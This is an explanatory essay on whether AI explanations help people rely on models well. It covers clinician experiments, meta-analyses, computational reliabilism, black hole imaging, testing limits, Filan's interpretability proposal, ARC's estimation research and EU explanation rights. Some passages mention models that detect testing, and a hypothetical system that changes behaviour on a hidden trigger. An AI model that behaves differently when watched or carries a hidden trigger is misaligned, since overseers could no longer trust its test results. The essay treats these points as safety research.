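In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. They first assessed two cases without AI, and were right 73.0% of the time. Each then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half also saw image-based explanations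 of what the model had relied on.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | -11.3 | -15.5 to -7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | -9.1 | -13.2 to -4.9 |

The explanations recovered only 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, with an interval from -2.7 to 7.2, so a useful benefit and a small harm are both possible. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left about a third of the loss.

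The explanations made the fault visible by explicitly highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, as Healthcare Dive notes, so many had no particular reason to look for a pattern of errors.

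The clinicians also had a harder task than the expert who read the pneumonia model. An additive model's asthma term applies to every patient, so a reader can find the fault by looking at it alone. The clinicians had to infer a general fault from explanations of three predictions. The study is therefore good evidence against relying on local explanations as a safeguard, but weaker evidence about globally readable models.

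### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

These experiments are several years old, but newer meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, also find that explanations add little on average. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 27 articles about classification tasks. People who had an AI's predictions and explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people who had the predictions alone, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with explanations would outscore a random person with predictions alone about 52.5% of the time.

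Even this small gain may be an overestimate. It was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk, and once Haag left out the high-risk studies, the average was no longer statistically significant. The gain did not differ clearly between feature scores, similar examples and counterfactual explanations. Haag measured accuracy, so these results do not show separately how well people rejected wrong advice.

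Specialists show a similar pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time when working alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% when explanations accompanied the predictions. The increase from adding explanations was not statistically significant.

Explanations help with some tasks. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), non-experts inspected products for defects. Those using an explainable AI found 11.5 percentage points more of the defects than those using a black box. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to defective and sound products, was 6.3 points higher. The result remained significant however the researchers excluded inattentive participants. The explanations may have helped because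 a defect is easy to see once someone knows where to look, so people could quickly check the AI's claim.

The effect on trust is also modest. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Most of the studies used questionnaires, which record whether people trust a system but not whether that trust is warranted.

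The evidence for language models is less clear. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller group of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The improvement over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation, which is more encouraging than Haag's result.

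But this comparison is between different experiments, which may also have differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory and do not claim that the explanations caused the improvement. The combined scores also do not separate following good advice from rejecting bad advice. So it is still uncertain whether explanations help people catch a language model's mistakes. Atf and Lewis also note that the steps that a language model writes out before its answer may not be the real reasons for it.

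### Why an explanation can increase over-reliance

The apartment experiments suggest that too much visible detail can distract people from the case they are judging. People may also assume that a system able to give reasons is competent, and then pay less attention to the reasons themselves. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to follow an AI's suggestions, whether correct or not, without improving the human-AI team's performance.

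In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues looked for this mechanism in a 2026 experiment in which 200 people sorted items by price. They counted harmful switches, in which participants abandoned a correct first judgement for wrong advice, and helpful switches, in which they replaced a wrong judgement with correct advice. Explanations had two opposing effects on harmful switches. Greater perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer of them. But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger feeling that the AI was responsible for the outcome, and both of these went with more harmful switches. There were no comparable effects on helpful switches. The researchers randomised only the explanations, so the links between trust, responsibility and switching are correlations.

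Checking an explanation also takes effort, which is often hard to justify for a single case. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and a two-minute check catches half of its errors. The user then spends 80 minutes on checks for each error she catches. She may reasonably skip the checks if errors do little harm, but a hospital that relies on her to catch them would be mistaken. An explanation reduces this effort only if checking it is easier than solving the case. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice?* (2026), a review of recent experiments, concludes that users' engagement is valuable but takes effort. It also argues that research largely overlooks realistic decisions, so it remains uncertain how much effort engagement takes at work.

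### Designs that do better

The apartment experiments suggest two simple changes. A program can warn users when a case is unusual, which helped in a randomised comparison. Users can also record their own judgement before they see the model's. The evidence for this is weaker, because it comes from comparing separate experiments that differed in other ways.

Feedback may matter more than the explanation itself. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies that compared people, AI and the two together. Where participants saw explanations but never learned the right answers, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Where participants had both explanations and feedback, the two together did about 0.3 better, though the range of uncertainty included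 zero. Feedback made no clear difference without explanations. Perhaps people need to see how an AI's reasons relate to its errors before they can use those reasons to judge its advice.

Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, however, and none randomly varied it. Feedback on past cases does not prepare people for every new kind of error. In the apartment experiments, participants learned the actual prices during practice and still accepted much of the inflated price for the three bathrooms. Explanations also don't necessarily teach people to do the task themselves. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), participants did better while they had AI help, with or without explanations, but returned to their original level when the researchers took the help away.

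Explanations can sometimes prompt people to rethink a case. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology* reports that when people and an AI had both misread a radiology report, seeing the explanation for the AI's wrong answer moved people towards the right one. A poor explanation may be useful in this way if the reader knows enough to recognise the flaw.

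*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* identifies 11 of 57 studies in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Relevant explanations, signals of the AI's certainty, agreement with clinical reasoning and feedback on the AI's performance all influenced this match. In one of the studies, which deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations, clinicians given explanations were better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. Three of the 11 also found some over-reliance or related bias, particularly when the explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

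Feedback is hard to provide in many of the settings where people most want explanations. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

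## Justifying reliance without a readable model

On average, people do little better with a model's predictions and explanations than with its predictions alone, so an institution may want grounds for trust that don't depend on users reading explanations. Most people who own a thermometer could not explain how it works. They rely on it because the manufacturer calibrated it and because thermometers have usually been right. Several philosophers argue that similar evidence can justify relying on a complex model.

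### Computational reliabilism

The best-known version of this view is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek set out in *Grounds for trust* (2018). They adapt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes the next cup more likely to be good than a lucky cup from an unreliable machine does. The drinker doesn't have to know how the machine works.

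Durán and Formanek apply this to computer simulations. In their reading of Humphreys's definition, a simulation is opaque because nobody can access all of its steps and check them. If the simulation is reliable, a scientist can be justified in believing its results without doing either. But they add a requirement that Goldman's theory lacks, which is that a scientist who calls a method reliable must be able to give reasons. They list four sources of such reasons:

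- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements.
- *Robustness analysis.* Scientists build models in different ways and see whether the results agree. One team compared a simulation of individual Italians in an epidemic with a simulation of travel between cells on a map.
- *A history of successes and failures* with similar methods.
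- *Expert knowledge*, which is weak evidence by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Each source depends on other methods that must also be reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends computational reliabilism to machine learning. He calls a justification internal to the algorithm if it depends on tracing how the algorithm reached its output, and he includes LIME's explanations in this category. Computational reliabilism is external because it depends on evidence about how people designed, tested and used the algorithm. Durán calls this evidence "reliability indicators" and divides it into three types. He illustrates them with a system from the company BenevolentAI that led researchers to baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19.

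| Type of indicator | What it covers | Baricitinib example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Error rates, data handling, tests on unfamiliar data | The system used a search method with a good record |
| Scientific practice | Expert judgement, links to accepted theory | It drew on known relations between genes, diseases and drugs |
| Social scrutiny | Debate, replication, further experiments | Other doctors warned of dangers to patients with weak immune systems |

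Durán's example of an unreliable system is a 2016 neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang claimed could identify criminals from their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions, and reported an AUC of 0.954. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán still denies that its output could justify calling anyone a criminal, because the network had no connection to what researchers know about crime.

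This seems to conflict with his own definition of a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time. A stricter reliabilist might say that high accuracy is enough if it holds for new faces, but the network's accuracy probably would not hold. Suppose the network flags 90% of people with convictions and 10% of everyone else. In a collection like Wu and Zhang's, where about 40% of the people were wanted or convicted, roughly 85% of the flags would be correct. In a population where 1% of people have convictions, about 8% would be correct. Background knowledge matters to a reliabilist because it helps predict whether a good test result will carry over to other cases.

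Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. The cancer treatments recommended by IBM's Watson for Oncology often differed from those chosen by local doctors in South Korea and Denmark, despite the system's reported success in the United States. Durán also counts the asthma pattern as a failure of reliability, even though it was statistically correct, because doctors assume that a risk score compares patients who receive the same care. But the pneumonia researchers found that pattern by reading a rule, so external scrutiny sometimes requires a readable model to identify what to check.

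The theory is also incomplete as a guide to practice. Durán does not say how to weigh indicators that conflict, such as high accuracy and expert doubt, and he leaves others to work out which indicators matter in a particular case.

### Using a model to discover or to justify

Scientists can avoid much of this difficulty if they use an opaque model only to find a hypothesis. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) draws on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between how people arrive at an idea and how they justify it. A chemist's idea can come from a dream and still be justified if experiments support it.

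One of Duede's cases comes from knot theory, where mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometric properties were related to an algebraic property called its signature, but did not know how. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then identified the three geometric properties that the network's accuracy depended on most. They used these to guess a formula, corrected it after finding counterexamples, and then proved a theorem. The proof does not rely on the network, so the theorem's certainty does not depend on how accurate the network was.

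In his other case, geophysicists trained a network to forecast where aftershocks follow an earthquake. It reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the existing theory. The researchers compared its forecasts with known physical quantities and found three that explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts. This gave them a reason to revise the theory, and they could test the revision without the network. The network may not have been necessary. In a 2019 reply in *Nature*, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo reported that a logistic regression with two parameters forecast aftershocks about as well.

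Duede thinks opacity is still a serious problem when the model's output is itself the conclusion. He says nobody has yet justified such outputs without appealing to either the network's internal logic or "mere inductive grounds", such as accuracy on held-out data. Reliabilists would reply that inductive evidence is often good enough, as it is for thermometers. Their disagreement matters most outside science. A mathematician can wait for a proof, but a doctor who has to decide tonight whether to admit a patient is using the risk score as a conclusion.

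### Black hole imaging

Astronomers also have to treat some outputs as conclusions. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world into a virtual dish about as wide as the Earth. The gaps between the telescopes are large, so many different images fit the data, and algorithms have to fill the gaps with assumptions. Analysis already takes years. The 2019 image of the black hole M87* used data from 2017, and an image published in 2025 used data from 2021. Planned extensions would observe for months each year instead of about a week, and machine learning could help the analysis keep up.

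Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, ask when astronomers could trust such methods without being able to read them. They set two conditions for every use. The training data must cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and researchers must track the biases that their choices introduce. For repeated observations of a familiar object, researchers must also have tested the method on cases where other methods have already given an answer. For observations that go beyond anything seen before, the result must also agree with those from independent methods.

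Their model case is a search for asteroid trails in Hubble Space Telescope images. Volunteers found 1,488 trails, and researchers used the volunteers' classifications to train an opaque classifier. The classifier then found 2,487 more candidates, of which the researchers confirmed 1,701. Only 68% of the classifier's candidates were correct, but the final list was reliable because people had checked it. Checking the candidates does not reveal how many trails the classifier missed.

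An example from cosmology shows why the range of training data matters. A network trained on simulated universes could estimate the density of matter to within about 10% from the properties of a single galaxy. But it failed on galaxies from a different simulation program, and a network trained on galaxies from the second program failed on those from the first. These failures were hard to explain because nobody could tell what either network had learned.

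PRIMO, a machine learning method that has produced an image of M87* twice as sharp as the 2019 original, only partly meets the conditions. It uses patterns learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes to fill in details finer than the telescopes can detect. Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers should not treat these details as reliable, because no independent method can check them. Agreement between PRIMO and the 2019 image is also weaker evidence than it seems. PRIMO's simulations used an estimate of the black hole's mass that came partly from the 2019 analysis, so the two methods could share an error.

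The black hole at the centre of our own galaxy is a harder case, because none of the simulations passes all 11 tests astronomers have set for it. They do not know whether the physics, the measurements or the numerical methods are at fault. A method trained on these simulations could inherit their errors even if its every step were readable.

Doboszewski and Elder conclude that if researchers can establish the reliability of opaque methods for black holes, they can probably do so in many easier fields. Their conclusion holds only for fields with similar checks. Although black holes are remote, astronomers can compare an opaque method's image with those that several other algorithms produce from the same data. Lenders have no such check on the applicants they refuse.

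### How many tests a rare failure requires

Where checks exist, the number of them limits what they can establish. Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial. The chance that it passes $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $p$, a tester needs this chance to be at most 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln (1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

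A tester who sees no failures in n independent trials can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a model made no lethal mistake on any of the 4,352 patients in the pneumonia test set, the tester could conclude only that the rate of such mistakes was below about one in 1,450. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if there is one failure. If a person needed a minute to judge each output, three million trials would take about 25 years of full-time work. A system that fails once in a million requests and answers a million a day would still fail about once a day.

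The rule of three is an obstacle when one failure would be catastrophic, but for many purposes it does not matter. A pneumonia score that is wrong about one patient in five can still be useful, and a few hundred patients are enough to measure an error rate of that size fairly well.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, point out that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and then behave differently on new inputs. They conclude that standard testing cannot give enough assurance about widely deployed, generally intelligent systems. More trials of the same kind would not distinguish the two networks.

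Some of Anthropic's models appear to detect when they are being tested. For such a model, three million successful trials would be evidence about how it behaves when it detects a test, and might reveal very little about how it behaves otherwise. A reliabilist can correctly answer that the model is still reliable under those conditions, but the people relying on it need it to be reliable outside the test.

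### Filan's case for understanding the mechanism

Someone who understood how a model works might not need to wait for a failure to discover a problem. In *An analytic perspective on AI alignment* (2020), the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan proposes that developers inspect a powerful system before deploying it to determine whether it could cause human extinction and might try to. He assumes that if this check were simple, developers would do it and would not deploy a system that failed.

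Filan gives several reasons why training and testing cannot replace this check. Nobody can simulate every situation that the head of a large company might face. A system in use also changes its surroundings, and people may learn to exploit it. In one of his examples, a system behaves well until it is given the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, and then acts differently. Nobody knows those factors today, so testers cannot include them in a test, but a person who understood the system might find the part that checks for them.

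For this to work, developers need a trustworthy way to read the network. Filan does not want a machine learning system to do the reading unless someone has already made that system transparent and verified it. Natural language autoencoders and neuron labels written by another language model do not meet this standard. Developers also need a theory of what to look for, with definitions of terms such as "belief" and "optimisation" that they can apply before running the system. Filan admits that satisfactory definitions do not exist and that nobody knows whether developers can extract the necessary information from a network in a reasonable time.

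A commenter on the post supported the research but doubted that it would prevent catastrophes in this way. Engineers design laptops to be understandable and write good textbooks about them, yet the commenter, despite years of training in computer science, did not claim to fully understand how a laptop works. Neural networks have none of these advantages. Researchers had already spent several years on one image classifier, so human effort made up more than 99% of its total cost.

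The commenter expected this effort to grow at least in proportion to the size of the model, and probably faster. If a network becomes 100 times larger, understanding each part separately takes 100 times as much work, and checking every pair of parts for interactions takes about 10,000 times as much. Training networks to be easier to read could reduce the work, and Filan cites a paper on training networks so that small decision trees can imitate them. The commenter replied that on the paper's hardest task, recognising certain speech sounds, the tree had an AUC of about 0.75 and the neural network about 0.95.

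Filan answered that only the developers need to understand the system, that he was working on networks with separable parts, and that planning might follow cleaner rules than image recognition. He agreed that the question was open. AI tools have since made it much easier to label neurons, but the tools do the interpreting, which his rule requires the developers to do.

### Explanations that no person can read

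The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, is trying to keep the benefits of understanding a mechanism without requiring a person to understand it. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the goal is to estimate how often a model $M$ produces a catastrophic output. A second program, $C$, returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 if it is not, so this frequency is the average of $C(M(x))$ over the inputs $x$ that the model will receive. Developers could then train the model to reduce this average.

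Random testing is hopeless if catastrophes are extremely rare, but knowledge of the structure can help. Suppose $C$ returns 1 only when three separate conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

Measuring this probability directly would take about $10^{18}$ samples, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million in all. But the estimate from separate measurements assumes that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

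ARC expects the structure of real networks to be far more complicated than this. Its researchers therefore imagine an explanation written in a formal language, possibly as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. An algorithm would use it to calculate the estimate. ARC wants the algorithm to understand the network fully, whereas most interpretability research aims for partial human understanding.

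The central conjecture is the "matching sampling principle". In simplified form, it states that for every network $M_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ there is an explanation $\pi$, not much longer than $\theta$, that lets an estimator $G$ satisfy

$$\bigl(G(\theta, \pi, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\bigr)^2 \le \varepsilon^2 \, \mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$$

in about the time it takes to run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. (Here $M_\theta$ includes the catastrophe detector.) With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the estimator has time for 10,000 runs and must be as accurate as a random sample of 10,000. To stop the explanation from simply containing the answer, the full version requires the estimator to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network.

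The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it may never assume that a network behaves the same on untested inputs as on tested ones. Suppose a network takes $n$ bits and outputs 1 on all 100 tested inputs, and nothing else suggests an average above zero. A sampling method would estimate the average output as 1. A mechanistic estimator would answer $100/2^n$, counting only the tested inputs, until an explanation justified expecting the same output elsewhere. This requirement is meant to protect against a model that behaves well only when tested.

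Matching random sampling would not be enough for rare catastrophes. If the true rate is one in a million, the typical error of a sample of 10,000 is about one in 100,000, ten times the rate. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better on trained networks, because they contain more structure to exploit.

So far the successes involve much simpler objects than language models. ARC reports algorithms that compete with sampling on several random mathematical problems, such as estimating how likely a random logical formula is to be true. In a later overview, one of ARC's researchers describes an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons without attention heads. From the input distribution, it calculates the averages, spreads and higher-order statistics of each layer in turn. On average over random weights, it estimates the network's mean output more efficiently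 than sampling does.

Training gives a network structure that random weights lack, and the programme has made least progress on handling this structure. According to the overview, ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of finding such structure and giving it to an estimator. ARC plans to watch the network during training, because the structure might be too hard to find in a finished network. It has also spent little time on realistic inputs or on defining which outputs count as good. The programme therefore gives no reason to trust a deployed model today. If it succeeds, people will still need grounds for trusting the estimator, probably including proofs and a record of correct estimates in cases where sampling can check them.

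### Reasons owed to the person affected

Even a perfect estimate of a model's failure rate would not explain why a lender refused a particular applicant. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants and is right about 95% of them. That record may justify the lender's policy, but it does not help the 500 people who were wrongly refused find out about the mistake. One applicant's file might contain someone else's unpaid debt. To have the error corrected, she needs to know that the debt counted against her.

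European law already treats this as a separate duty. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

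The Court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not easily understand either. It suggested that a company might meet the duty by telling a person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' rights.

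A company can find the effect of different data by rerunning the model, without a surrogate. If it uses a surrogate to describe the procedure, high fidelity is not enough, because the explanation must cover the principles the company actually applied.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that significantly affect a person and that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most credit-scoring systems. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

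It is less clear when people can start to use this right. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, the first of them until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it may already formally apply. However, it depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which the European Commission had also proposed to postpone. If those rules are not yet in force, a refused applicant may be unable to use Article 86 before December 2027.

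Until then she can rely on the GDPR, but its right to an explanation of the logic covers only fully automated decisions. In 2023 the Court held that producing a credit score can count as one if the lender draws strongly on the score. If a loan officer gives the score little weight, the applicant may have no right under this provision to learn how the model produced it.
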